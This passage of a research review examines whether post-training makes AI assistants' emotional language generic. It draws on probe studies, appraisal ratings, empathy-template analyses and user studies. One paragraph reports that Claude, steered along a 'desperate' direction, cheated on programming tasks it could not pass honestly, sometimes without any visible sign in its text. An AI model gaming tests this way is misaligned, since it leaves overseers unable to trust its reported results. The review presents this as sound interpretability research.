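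### What each study varied and measured

The table lists the main comparisons. The last column gives the property that each measure comes closest to.

| Study | What differed between the versions | What the researchers measured | Nearest property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | Training stage and training data | Differences among 16 replies to one prompt | Variety |
| Li and colleagues | Training stage, and the prompt format after the base model | Share of story sentences in each family of emotions | Tone of fiction |
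| Krasitskii and colleagues | SFT, DPO or PPO, and the weight of the KL penalty | Spread of sentiment across summaries | Intensity |
| Kim and Khalid | Requests and sampled replies in DPO | Achieved emotion against requested emotion | Intensity |
| *Gemma Needs Help* | Before and after DPO, and base against finished models | Frustration in the model's own responses | The assistant's expressed emotion |
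| Zhan and colleagues | Before and after reinforcement learning on counselling preferences | Rated empathy and repeated tactics | Empathy and variety of tactics |
| Chandra and colleagues | SFT alone against SFT and DPO | Match with people's comments in eight word categories | Broad emotional vocabulary |
| Wang, Ma and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with and without written thoughts | Mood of simulated users | User satisfaction |
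| *When Empathy Misses the Goal* | Base model, SFT and DPO | Advice that fails to serve the user's goal | Fit to the user's aims |

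## Whether models still tell apart the emotions they do not name

The comparisons of training stages measured what models write, which doesn't show why a reply is generic. When an assistant tells the humiliated employee "you must be upset", its internal activity may not distinguish humiliation from guilt, or it may distinguish them without the difference affecting the reply. For emotions that are far apart, such as grief and rage, most of the evidence suggests that models represent more differences internally than they express in writing. There is also little sign that post-training (all the training between the base model and the finished assistant) removes these distinctions. The decisive comparison is still missing for pairs as close as humiliation and guilt.

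### Asking models to name the feeling

The simplest test is to ask a model what someone feels. Shu and colleagues did this with EXPRESS, their collection of about 33,700 Reddit posts in which they hid the writers' own emotion words. The posts average 259 words and together contain 251 different emotion words. The 14 models they tested predicted the exact word with low accuracy, although some captured the basic emotions behind it. The newest were GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families, so the results are from an earlier generation of models.

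A low score on EXPRESS is also hard to interpret, because the 251 words to choose from include many near-synonyms. One writer describes "feeling ___ after getting a role in a movie" and worries that the director will find out they can't act. The hidden word is "afraid", so exact matching would count "nervous" as wrong, although many readers would accept it.

Inoshita and colleagues compared the full spread of models' labels with the full spread of people's, which avoids the problem of assuming a single right answer. They collected 40 answers per comment from each of four models, using 2,000 comments from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people labelled using 27 emotion categories plus neutral. The models' average Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's labels, where 0 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.45 (Qwen3-8B) to 0.59 (Claude Haiku 4.5). GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.56.

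RoBERTa, a much older and smaller model, scored 0.30 after training on GoEmotions labels. On comments where all the labellers agreed, it scored 0.10, while the four general models scored between 0.31 and 0.56. RoBERTa may have been trained on some of these comments, but its lead suggests that part of the gap arises because the general models haven't learned how these labellers use the 28 labels. Three of the general models chose "disapproval" 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people did, and "neutral" 12 to 14 points less often. They seem to have had a lower threshold for calling a comment emotional, which is different from failing to detect emotion.

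*Too Categorical to be Human* includes a naming test on newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The test uses CoRE, a set of 270 everyday scenarios written to evoke 15 emotions. The researchers removed the emotion word from each scenario and asked eight models to say in a sentence what they would feel, 17 times per scenario. A judge model then read the 17 sentences, without seeing the scenario, and chose the emotion they described.

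The judge chose the intended emotion for 46 to 57 per cent of scenarios, compared with 7 per cent by chance. The newest models did only slightly better than the older ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 57 per cent and GPT-5.6 Luna 55, while o4-mini reached 52. The judge identified guilt, sadness, fear, disgust, pride and frustration at least three-quarters of the time. It identified anger in at most 36 per cent of the anger scenarios for any model, and contempt in none of the contempt scenarios.

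Every model misread scenarios as frustration more often than as any other emotion. "Frustrated" is milder than "angry" or "contemptuous" and fits more situations, so this pattern resembles the move towards generic labels that preference training might cause. People might also have called many of these situations frustrating, but the study gives no comparable score for them because its human participants saw the emotion word.

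None of these tests can show whether a model that labels an insult "frustrated" failed to detect the anger or detected it but tends to use the milder word.

### Information that the answer leaves out

Iyer and colleagues examined the answers and internal activity of seven small models, using 36,308 GoEmotions comments with a single agreed label. Without a list of labels to choose from, the models named the right emotion for only 8 to 16 per cent of comments, and 19 to 49 per cent of their answers matched none of the 28 labels. Supplying the list raised accuracy to between 21 and 27 per cent in the six larger models, but it barely changed how their internal activity grouped the comments. Some of the errors therefore came from how the models worded their answers.

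These accuracies understate how well the models identify emotions. "Neutral" was the label for 35 per cent of the comments, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have been more accurate than every model without identifying any emotions.

To study the internal activity, Iyer and colleagues used a standard method that sorts items into a chosen number of groups by similarity, without seeing any labels. They then measured how clearly the groups separated:

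silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a comment's average distance from the others in its own group, and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 for groups that overlap.

In all seven models, the score was highest with two groups, which largely matched positive and negative emotions (balanced accuracy 78 to 84 per cent). Finer structure appeared with more groups. When the researchers made 28 groups, two comments with the same label landed in the same group 14 to 18 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 6 per cent for comments labelled with different emotions from the same family and about 3 per cent for those from different families.

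Linear probes recovered much of this finer information, which is compatible with a clear split into positive and negative. Suppose a model's activity consisted of two numbers. The first is 10 for pleasant messages and −10 for unpleasant ones, and the second is 1 for guilt and −1 for humiliation. Sorting messages into two groups by overall similarity would put guilt and humiliation together, because the gap between pleasant and unpleasant messages is ten times larger than the gap between guilt and humiliation. A probe could still separate guilt from humiliation perfectly by using only the second number.

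Iyer and colleagues point out that people's labels in GoEmotions also cluster into broad positive and negative groups, so coarse grouping isn't unique to models. All seven models were instruction-trained, so the cause of the grouping remains open.

A probe can show that information is present in a model's internal activity, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers can change that activity and see whether the model's answer changes. Keeman (2026) did this in *Whether, Not Which* with short texts that evoke an emotion without naming one. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and a photograph and a small urn across from it.

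Keeman copied the internal activity from one text into a model while it processed another. In the three models with reported results, the answer changed to the emotion of the copied text in 45 to 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 12.5 per cent expected by chance. The models' answers therefore depended on this activity. The rate was 75 to 88 per cent for texts that did contain emotion words.

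Keeman also found that models detect the presence of emotion more easily than they identify which emotion it is. Probes separated emotional from neutral texts almost perfectly, even in the early layers of a model with 1 billion parameters. Separating eight emotions was harder, especially in the smallest models. A model that detects distress but not its kind might reasonably write "that sounds really hard". In the models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, however, the gap between the two tasks was only one or two percentage points.

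### Base models compared with instruction-tuned ones

Keeman ran the same tests on the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. The table gives two results for each. The probe score measures how well a probe identifies which of eight emotions a text without emotion words evokes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The silhouette measures how tightly texts cluster by emotion, whether or not they contain emotion words.

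| Model | Probe, base | Probe, tuned | Silhouette, base | Silhouette, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.954 | 0.933 | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.044 | 0.091 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.089 | 0.038 |

Probe scores fell slightly after instruction tuning in all three models, but the confidence intervals for the base and tuned versions overlap. If the tuning had erased the distinctions between the eight emotions, the scores would have dropped much further.

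A silhouette score of 0.091 means that a text is roughly 9 per cent closer to others with the same emotion than to those with the nearest other emotion. Tuning raised this figure from about 4 per cent to 9 in the larger Llama model and lowered it from about 9 per cent to 4 in Gemma. After tuning, the Llama model grouped texts more by emotion than by whether they contained emotion words, while Gemma did the reverse.

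Keeman concludes from the Llama results that instruction tuning reorganises emotional information the base model already has. The probe scores support the claim that the base model has this information, but only the larger Llama supports the claim that tuning reorganises it. The smaller Llama barely changed, and Gemma's results contradict the claim. Keeman treats the analysis as exploratory, and all six silhouette scores are close to 0, so the emotions overlapped heavily in every version.

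The test is also too easy to show whether models keep fine distinctions. Its eight emotions include grief, rage, terror and ecstasy, which few people would confuse. A model could stop distinguishing guilt from humiliation and still get the same score. The probes may also have relied partly on topic. Keeman had only four texts on each topic, and tested whether texts about different topics resembled each other more when they shared an emotion. None of the 48 results was significant after correction for the number of tests.

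Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, also compare base and tuned models. They had sentences rewritten to express different emotions and found the average direction of a model's activity for each emotion. They then compared these directions with those from eight collections of human-written text. For English text, the similarity rose from 0.84 in the base model to 0.93 in the tuned one for Llama 3.1, and from 0.88 to 0.90 for OLMo 2.

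A tuned model therefore represents an emotion more consistently across different kinds of writing. But that doesn't show that it separates emotions better, since the directions for two emotions can each become more stable while moving closer together. Probe accuracy measures separation more directly, and tuning had no consistent effect on it. For English text, it fell from 0.47 to 0.40 in Llama and rose from 0.42 to 0.47 in OLMo. For other languages, it rose from 0.40 to 0.45 in Llama and stayed at 0.45 in OLMo.

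The tuned versions in both studies had been through several kinds of training, so even a clear difference would not have shown the effect of preference training alone.

### Models' ideas of emotions are sharper than people's

In the main experiment of *Too Categorical to be Human*, finished models separated emotions more sharply than people do. If preference training merged emotions inside a model, its ideas of guilt and shame should instead be blurred.

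The researchers asked 72 people in the United States and eight models to imagine being in the CoRE scenarios and feeling the emotion each was written to evoke. Both groups then rated each situation on 17 scales from 1 to 11, including how pleasant it was, how much effort it needed and who was responsible for it. Psychologists call such evaluations appraisals, and a long-standing theory holds that emotions differ in the appraisals that produce them. Guilt, for instance, involves seeing oneself as responsible.

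Each scenario has 17 ratings, so it is a point in a 17-dimensional space, and each emotion is a cloud of points. The researchers calculated how far the points in one cloud would have to move to match another. They also split each emotion's cloud into random halves and measured the distance between them to see how much scenarios with the same emotion vary.

Each human rating was an average of about four people's answers, so it contained random error that the models' ratings did not. That error makes a cloud look more spread out, so the researchers added the same amount of error to the models' ratings in the last column of the table.

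| | People | Eight models | Models with matching error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between emotions | 4.65 | 5.31 to 5.44 | 5.17 to 5.31 |
| Spread within one emotion | 3.60 | 2.15 to 2.80 | 2.96 to 3.43 |
| Distance divided by spread | 1.29 | 1.90 to 2.53 | 1.51 to 1.80 |

The models placed emotions about 15 per cent further apart than people did, and their spread was 22 to 40 per cent smaller. Random error accounts for a good part of this. After adjusting for it, every model still separated emotions more sharply than people did, and seven of the eight had a reliably smaller spread.

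The models' ratings also distinguished shame from guilt better than people's ratings did. A classifier trained to identify the emotion from the 17 ratings misclassified 47 per cent of the shame scenarios as guilt when it used people's ratings, and 23 per cent when it used the models'. The models' ratings also separated emotions by who was responsible for the situation, whereas people's ratings showed no significant separation of this kind. Responsibility is a large part of the difference between what the employee whose colleague took the blame feels and what the one whose colleagues laughed feels. If a model calls both of them "upset", it is therefore unlikely that the reason is that it cannot distinguish the two feelings.

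Sharp boundaries have a drawback, because real cases of an emotion differ. One person may feel guilty about forgetting a birthday, another about lying and a third about surviving an accident. If a model's representation of guilt varies too little, it may use the right word for all three people but give them similar advice. The mutual information between emotion and word would be high, but the replies would still miss something about each person.

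### The same test at six points in training

The researchers repeated the rating task with six versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Two were versions of the unfinished base model, one taken during pretraining and one after "mid-training", a further stage on text rich in reasoning. The other four were the finished base model and the Instruct models after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning. Each version gave 4,590 ratings, one for every combination of scenario and question.

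At the pretraining checkpoint, the model separated emotions less sharply than people did, although its ratings already varied less within each emotion. Mid-training caused the largest change and produced the sharp boundaries seen in finished models. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning did not meaningfully change the distance between emotions or the spread within them.

The researchers took each rating to be the number from 1 to 11 that the model gave the highest probability, so that base models would not be penalised for ignoring the requested format. After post-training, the probabilities were more concentrated on a single number, but the ratings still described the emotions in much the same way. Replies from the same line of models lost much of their variety over the stages of post-training, so an assistant's replies can evidently become more alike while its ideas of the emotions stay as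 distinct as before.

This is the closest existing test of whether DPO erases emotional distinctions, because it compares the model immediately before and after that stage. The result counts against the idea that preference training makes models confuse one emotion with another, but the test has three limitations. The prompts named the emotion, so the test measured what the model associates with the word "guilt", not whether it can recognise guilt in a message. A model could distinguish guilt from other emotions when given the word, yet fail to identify it in the story about the colleague who took the blame. The ratings are also answers to questions, so they are only indirect evidence of the model's internal activity. Finally, the test covered only one fairly small model, Olmo 3, whose preference data may contain few emotional conversations.

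### Emotion directions in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the internal activity of a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reflects feelings that a message doesn't name. They had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the model's activity over the stories for each word, and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them a direction for each emotion, which they could use as a probe.

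They also tried the probes on twelve messages, each written to suggest a different emotion. In one, someone reports a break-in while their phone is dying (afraid). In another, someone can't stop thinking about tomorrow's job interview (nervous), and in a third, someone has received an eviction notice after 18 months without work (desperate). Just before the reply, the model's activity generally matched the direction for the intended emotion. Fear, nervousness and desperation are fairly close, so telling them apart is a finer test than telling grief from rage. But the messages also describe quite different events, and there was only one for each emotion.

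In another test, a user writes that they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, raised activity along the "terrified" direction in the later layers, although the user still claimed to feel great. The probe was responding to the meaning of the situation rather than to emotional wording. The same method would suit the two messages about the manager, which also differ in only a few words.

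Internal activity can also affect what a model does without appearing in its wording. The researchers gave Claude programming tasks that it could not pass honestly, and strengthened or weakened its activity along the "desperate" direction. Claude cheated about 5 per cent of the time when they weakened this activity and about 70 per cent when they strengthened it. In one example they examined closely, the model cheated but showed no clear sign of desperation in its text. The experiment concerns the emotion of the assistant's own role, not the user's, but it shows that calm or neutral text is poor evidence of what a model represents.

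Sofroniew and colleagues measured activity along the emotion directions in Claude and its base model just before the reply. The two models' activity correlated at .83 for neutral prompts and .67 for emotionally challenging ones.

The shift towards less pleasant and less activated emotions was similar for both kinds of prompt, with a correlation of .90 between the changes. A uniform shift preserves distinctions such as the one between the humiliated employee and the guilty sibling. However, given the correlation of .67 for challenging prompts, some changes may depend on the message.

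The comparison is a weak test of fine distinctions for two reasons. Many of the challenging prompts were about the assistant, such as extravagant praise or a question about its possible retirement. The comparison also used activity from just before the reply, which predicted the reply's emotional content better (.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (.59). Its results therefore reflect the tone of the upcoming reply more than the model's reading of the user.

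The researchers also used the same probes on both models, assuming that each direction means the same thing before and after post-training. They cite other evidence that such directions are stable, but this comparison didn't test whether they are. Suppose the base model had different directions for "humiliated" and "guilty", and training merged them. Probes made from the finished model would then have nearly the same direction for both emotions. They would give nearly the same reading for both in the base model too, so the two emotions would appear to have been merged before training. To detect such a loss, researchers would need to make separate probes for each model.

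### Which explanation fits a generic reply

The evidence counts against the strongest version of the claim that models give generic replies because they can't tell feelings apart. Base and instruction-tuned models separate broad emotions about equally well, DPO left Olmo 3's representations of 15 emotions essentially unchanged, and Claude's internal activity distinguished feelings that users hadn't named. If preference training makes assistants say "upset" more often, it probably does so mainly by changing their word choice rather than their ability to tell emotions apart.

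That conclusion is less certain for similar emotions. Models still make many errors when they have to infer a feeling, and small models seem to detect distress more reliably than they identify what kind it is. Some replies may therefore be generic because the model is uncertain what the user feels. That uncertainty could already be present in the base model, in which case preference training would not have caused it.

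Researchers could tell these explanations apart by running probes and a naming test on the same pairs of messages, immediately before and after preference training. The table uses invented results to show what to look for. A probe that guessed would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Probe accuracy, before and after | Right word in the reply, before and after | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
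| 90%, 90% | 70%, 40% | The model still represents the difference but names it less often |
| 90%, 60% | 70%, 40% | Training has weakened the distinction inside the model |
| 60%, 60% | 40%, 40% | The model never represented the difference clearly |

Researchers would need to train new probes for each version of the model and test them on topics absent from the probes' training data, so that the probes couldn't succeed by detecting a topic, such as offices or birthdays, instead of the emotion. Researchers should also measure accuracy at two points, the end of the user's message and just before the reply. If accuracy fell only at the second point, the model might still have identified the feeling correctly and then prepared a generic answer.

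If the model still represents humiliation as a distinct emotion, developers might need only clearer instructions, or preference data that reward the right narrow word, to get the model to name it. If the model has lost the distinction or never had it, asking for more precise words would make it guess, and some users would get a precise description of a feeling they don't have.

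## What assistants say to people in distress

If models still represent most emotional distinctions internally, it matters how many appear in their replies. Researchers have compared thousands of supportive replies by assistants with replies by people, and a few have studied how users react over a whole conversation. The assistants' replies follow a recognisable pattern, and users often find them generic. But most of these studies record whether a reply comforts or advises, for example, and not which feeling it names. They also test fully trained assistants, so they can't show what preference training contributed.

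### A template for empathic replies

The most detailed comparison is *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues sorted the language of 3,265 replies by six models and 1,290 by people into ten "tactics".

| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry to hear that" |
| Validation | "You're not overreacting" |
| Empowerment | "You are going to get through this" |
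| Paraphrasing | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" |
| Reappraisal | "That was out of your control" |
| Self-disclosure | "I've had that happen to me before too" |
| Information | "Flying is the safest form of travel" |
| Advice | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
| Assistance | "Can I do anything to help?" |
| Questioning | "How are you feeling?" |

In the first study, three models each replied to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support, and 27 people with a background in psychology wrote 290 replies to the same posts. Human coders marked the tactics phrase by phrase. In the second study, newer models from the same three families replied to 1,000 posts, and the human reply to each was the most upvoted comment of at least 100 words. This time Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the tactics, with an average F1 score of 0.70 against the human coders, where 1 is perfect.

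In the first study, 97 to 100 per cent of each model's replies paraphrased the post and 90 to 96 per cent validated the writer's feelings. People also paraphrased in 91 per cent of their replies, but they used a wider range of tactics. Questions appeared in only 11 per cent of Llama 3.1's replies, 6 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's and 1 per cent of Qwen2.5's. This matters for specificity because a listener uses questions to find out whether someone who eats alone every night is lonely, homesick or bored.

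The researchers then wrote each reply as a sequence of tactics and searched for patterns that fitted as many replies as possible. The opening pattern they found runs as follows:

1. The reply may begin with an emotional expression.
2. It paraphrases and validates, in any order and any number of times.
3. It may add an emotional expression or an empowering statement.
4. It gives advice or information, or paraphrases again.

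In the full template, the reply then alternates between comforting tactics (validation, emotional expression, empowerment and reappraisal) and the tactics in step 4. The table gives the percentage of replies that matched and how much of a matching reply the full template covered.

| Writer | Matched the opening | Matched the full template | Covered by the full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a psychology background | 61 | 40 | 82 |
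| GPT-4 Turbo | 88 | 83 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92 | 85 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 | 91 | 90 | 92 |
| Reddit commenters | 12 | 6 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 69 | 88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88 | 83 | 91 |
| Qwen3 32B | 62 | 60 | 81 |

The researchers built the template from the data behind the first four rows, so the last four are the fairer test. The template still matched most of the newer models' replies.

The template is loose, since it allows seven of the ten tactics in many orders. It leaves out questioning, assistance and self-disclosure, which partly explains why so few Reddit comments matched. In 68 per cent of the Reddit comments, the writer shared their own experience, which an assistant can't honestly do. But even if every match came from the other 32 per cent, only 37 per cent of that group would have matched the opening, compared with 62 to 88 per cent of the newer models' replies.

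The researchers in the first study also gave people and models different instructions. They told people to write as a close friend would, at any length, and told the models to write as a peer supporter in 100 to 150 words. On the other hand, some of the human writers may have secretly used AI, in which case the real gap is larger.

### What the template leaves open

A reply can follow this template and still name the exact emotion. Under the coding guide, for example, both "You must be terrified" and "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" count as paraphrasing.

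One example of this is the GPT-4 Turbo reply that Gueorguieva and colleagues analyse in detail, written to someone whose anger at a video game had led to self-harm. The template covers 81 per cent of the reply, which includes six numbered tips. Yet the first sentence refers to "intense rage and frustration", which would not fit the guilty sibling or the lonely newcomer. The example shows that a formulaic structure and a narrow emotion word can occur together, but not that the model inferred the feeling, since it may have taken those words from the post. The researchers warn against concluding that the models reply identically in every context, although they expect users to notice the predictable rhythm after several conversations.

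The study can't show that the template comes from preference training either, because all six models were finished assistants. The template could come from pretraining text, from the example replies used in SFT, from preference training or from the prompt, which asked for an "appropriate and empathic" reply. The people with a psychology background matched the full template far more often than the Reddit commenters did, so the template may resemble what students of counselling learn. If developers' example replies were in that style, SFT alone could have taught it. As described earlier, raters gave the models' replies higher empathy scores than people's, which fits the idea that preference training reinforced the template. But if raters like the template, they would score it highly wherever the models had learned it.

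Researchers could run the matching test described earlier on the replies they already have. They could then repeat it with base models' replies to the same posts, which would start to show whether training had changed how specific the replies' wording is.

### Which feelings replies name

One study did count how often chatbots name emotions. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) gave 17 licensed therapists and seven chatbots the same two scripted scenarios. One was about a conflict between a girlfriend and parents, and the other was about depression and social anxiety that led to thoughts of suicide. The chatbots dated from May 2024 and included GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the companion app Replika.

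| Average per participant or chatbot | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the client's emotions | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Asked the client to elaborate | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Made suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Reassured | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |

Chatbots and therapists identified emotions the same number of times, but the chatbots wrote 3.6 times as much. They named a feeling about once every 1,000 words, compared with 3.6 times for the therapists, and surrounded those words with much more advice. The count doesn't show how specific the emotion words were or whether they were right.

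A model that has to choose an emotion word may choose a more specific one than the person it is describing. Shu and colleagues hid the emotion words in Reddit posts, had models guess them, and asked three expert coders to compare some of the guesses with the writers' own words. The coders preferred the model's word in 44 per cent of judgements and the writer's in 40 per cent. A common reason for choosing the model's word was that it described the experience more specifically. The coders often disagreed with one another, so the small lead means little, and filling in a blank is a different task from comforting someone. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that finished models have only generic labels available.

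Other studies measure emotional tone. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) used a standard word-counting program to compare replies to people who had experienced verbal harassment. On the program's scale from 0 to 100, the models' replies averaged 77 for positive tone, while replies from mental health professionals averaged 27 and those from other people 26. A reply full of hope and praise would score high whether it called the person "upset" or "humiliated". *AI in Mental Health* (2025) used classifiers to detect up to 27 emotions in models' answers to questions about depression, anxiety and stress. The classifiers identify the emotion an answer expresses, which may differ from the one it attributes to the reader.

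*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared how people and models revised the same argumentative essays. People usually changed the density of words in each emotion category by less than 5 per cent, while models increased emotional language overall, particularly words associated with positivity and trust. Assistants could similarly use more emotional words in their support replies without describing the user's feeling any more precisely.

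Replies can also vary with how distressed someone is but not with the kind of distress. In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026), Llama and OLMo models talked with simulated users. When the user's estimated distress was higher, Llama validated feelings 31 percentage points more often and explained things 27.5 points less often. OLMo validated feelings in 59 to 67 per cent of cases at every level of distress, but it expressed more sympathy and gave less advice as distress rose. Both models therefore adjusted to the severity of distress, but this kind of adjustment would give the humiliated employee and the guilty sibling the same reply if they were equally distressed.

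### Repetition over a conversation

Zhan and colleagues also studied 322 real conversations in which people sought emotional support from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. After using a tactic, the models used it again in their next reply 50 to 56 per cent of the time. In a separate set of 50 conversations, people supporting one another did so 27 per cent of the time.

The human replies in that set averaged only 21 words and two tactics, so they had fewer opportunities to repeat one. But length doesn't seem to explain everything. The models were much more likely to use a tactic if they had used it in their previous reply, whereas for people this made little difference.

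In 69 of the conversations, users also rated their experience. Those who received more repetitive support were less willing to use the assistant again (a correlation of −.29). This is weak evidence, because it was the only significant result among eight tests and would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Instructions alone can make replies show more understanding. When Zhan and colleagues described the ten tactics in the prompt and asked two small Qwen models to vary them, a judge model's score for understanding rose from 2.50 to 2.93 out of 5 for the smaller model and from 3.20 to 3.47 for the larger one. The replies stayed about the same length. The models could therefore supply some of what their ordinary replies lacked without further training.

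### Users who found GPT-4o's validation hollow

The clearest complaints about generic emotional language come from *MATE* (Hong, Choi and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 29 Korean adults aged 19 to 28 each talked with GPT-4o, and both the participant and GPT-4o answered 33 increasingly personal questions. The researchers adapted this procedure from one that psychologists use to help strangers become close. Participants rated how close they felt to GPT-4o after each of three stages, which lasted about 15 minutes each. GPT-4o was given a personality that matched the participant's, opposed it or was neutral.

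In interviews afterwards, participants often described GPT-4o's validation as generic and its tone as formulaic. One said it was "just picking keywords" and returning surface-level empathy. Any single reply looked supportive, and the problem became apparent only when GPT-4o gave the same validation no matter what the participant had said.

In one exchange published by Hong and colleagues, a participant said that staying at home during the pandemic had made them quite depressed, and that the time off that followed was also difficult. GPT-4o replied that it sounded as if they had "been through a lot", mentioned their club activities and suggested moving on to the next question. This comes close to the loss of specificity at issue here, because GPT-4o answered a fairly specific word with a broader phrase. However, Hong and colleagues chose the exchange to illustrate the complaint and didn't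 count how often this happened.

Participants nevertheless felt closer to GPT-4o with each stage, whatever they thought of its replies. Talking about oneself may create closeness even when the listener responds poorly. So a rising satisfaction score would not show that an assistant had understood its users.

Hong and colleagues then tried to fix the replies with a prompt. In a second study with 53 participants, GPT-4o drafted each reply, criticised the draft and rewrote it before the participant saw anything. The researchers instructed the model to sound more conversational and to offer empathy only when the user's concern suited its assigned personality.

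| | First study | With self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness after the first stage (1 to 7) | 2.26 | 2.87 |
| Colloquial markers | 0.24 | 1.09 |
| Formal markers | 1.32 | 0.00 |
| Markers of agreement, matching personality | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Markers of agreement, opposing personality | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Complaints of excessive positivity, matching personality | 1 of 13 people | 10 of 16 people |

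The replies became more natural, and participants felt closer to GPT-4o after the first stage, but the difference in closeness was no longer significant by the third. Many participants whose GPT-4o had a matching personality now found it too encouraging or agreeable to be sincere. The less formulaic tone had not made the replies depend more closely on what people said.

The two studies used separate groups of people, and the prompt changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which instruction caused which effect. The conversations were also about getting acquainted, and only some of the answers involved distress.

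Hong and colleagues also tested whether an automatic empathy measure would have detected the problem. They applied Sharma and colleagues' scheme, which grades emotional reactions and interpretations, to conversations from the second study. The scores didn't distinguish 20 participants who had found the empathy hollow or excessive from nine who had found it appropriate. With groups this small, only a large difference would have been detectable, but the result fits the earlier point that this scheme can give "That must be terrible" a high grade.

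### What users want, and what happens over weeks

In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), chatbot users said they felt understood when the other party went beyond repeating their words, worked through their situation in depth and remembered what they had said before. They also felt understood when their emotions were acknowledged. A reply that accurately called the employee "humiliated" but then gave stock advice would meet only part of this standard.

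*Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025) compared a chatbot designed to respond to users' emotions with one that was not. People who used the emotion-sensitive version found it more supportive, understanding and trustworthy. They also called it "friendly" and "very kind", so its warmth may have mattered more than how accurately it recognized their emotions.

Some people want something other than comfort. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), 22 people built their own support chatbots and used them for a week. Besides conventionally supportive characters, they created ones to confront a source of stress or discuss ideas. A standard comforting reply might not have met those needs, even if it named the person's emotion precisely.

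Studies that follow users for longer usually measure loneliness, relationships or general well-being. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to either talk to Replika or play word games for three weeks, to test the effect on their social lives. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained use of AI companions predicted lower well-being, through less interaction with other people. Neither study isolates the effect of an assistant's wording, so their results cannot show whether "humiliated" would have served a user better than "upset".

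There is also little evidence on whether a chatbot can teach people to name their own feelings. *CuentosIE* describes a chatbot that asks users to choose an emotion and then tells them a related story. Its developers consider it beneficial, but they left measuring users' emotional skills before and after use to future work. The best evidence that such teaching could work is still *From Knowledge to Differentiation*, a trial of 120 people that did not involve a chatbot.

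### What developers ask for

Developers' published guidelines emphasise warmth, honesty and safety in emotional conversations. OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec, whose purpose it explains in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). When it released a new version in 2025, OpenAI described the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". A later update, announced in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, states more explicitly that models should:

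- support users' real-world relationships
- avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be related to distress
- respond safely and empathetically to possible signs of delusion or mania
- pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide or self-harm risk

OpenAI also added emotional reliance on the assistant to its standard safety tests. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* adds that the assistant should encourage teenagers to seek trusted support offline when a conversation becomes risky.

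Anthropic's aims are similar. Its *Protecting well being of users* says that Claude should respond with empathy, be honest about its limitations as an AI and consider the user's wellbeing. It also describes efforts to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests.

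A rater who judged replies only on whether they were warm, empathetic and safe would have little reason to mark down "That sounds really hard, and I'm here to listen" for vagueness, because none of these standards concerns how precisely a reply names a feeling. A careful rater who considered the person's wellbeing might still prefer a reply that recognises humiliation.

A strict rule that a model must always name a precise emotion might teach it to sound perceptive even when it is guessing. This concern extends an example that Askell and colleagues use to explain why they generally prefer judgement to fixed rules. If Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about meeting people's needs.

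### When a broad word is reasonable

An assistant often knows very little about the person writing to it. In Scholich and colleagues' study, one therapist said the chatbot didn't know whether the client had met the girlfriend the night before or three years earlier. About half the therapists liked how a chatbot brought up "social anxiety" after only two messages, and the rest worried that the client would hear a diagnosis. "Social anxiety" is a clinical term, so it carries more risk than "embarrassed", but an early guess at any emotion can make someone feel that the assistant has stopped listening. Several words may fit even a long description, as the disagreement among Shu and colleagues' expert coders suggests.

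Cultural differences add to the uncertainty. One therapist in Scholich and colleagues' study objected to Replika's advice about the parents, because in some traditional families nobody argues with the father. The same conflict could involve more shame, duty or resentment in one family than in another, and an assistant may not be able to tell from a few messages. Most of the writers in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study came from North America and Europe, and the researchers dropped rarer forms of comfort, such as prayers and terms of endearment, from their list of tactics. The final list of ten may therefore miss ways of showing understanding that are common elsewhere.

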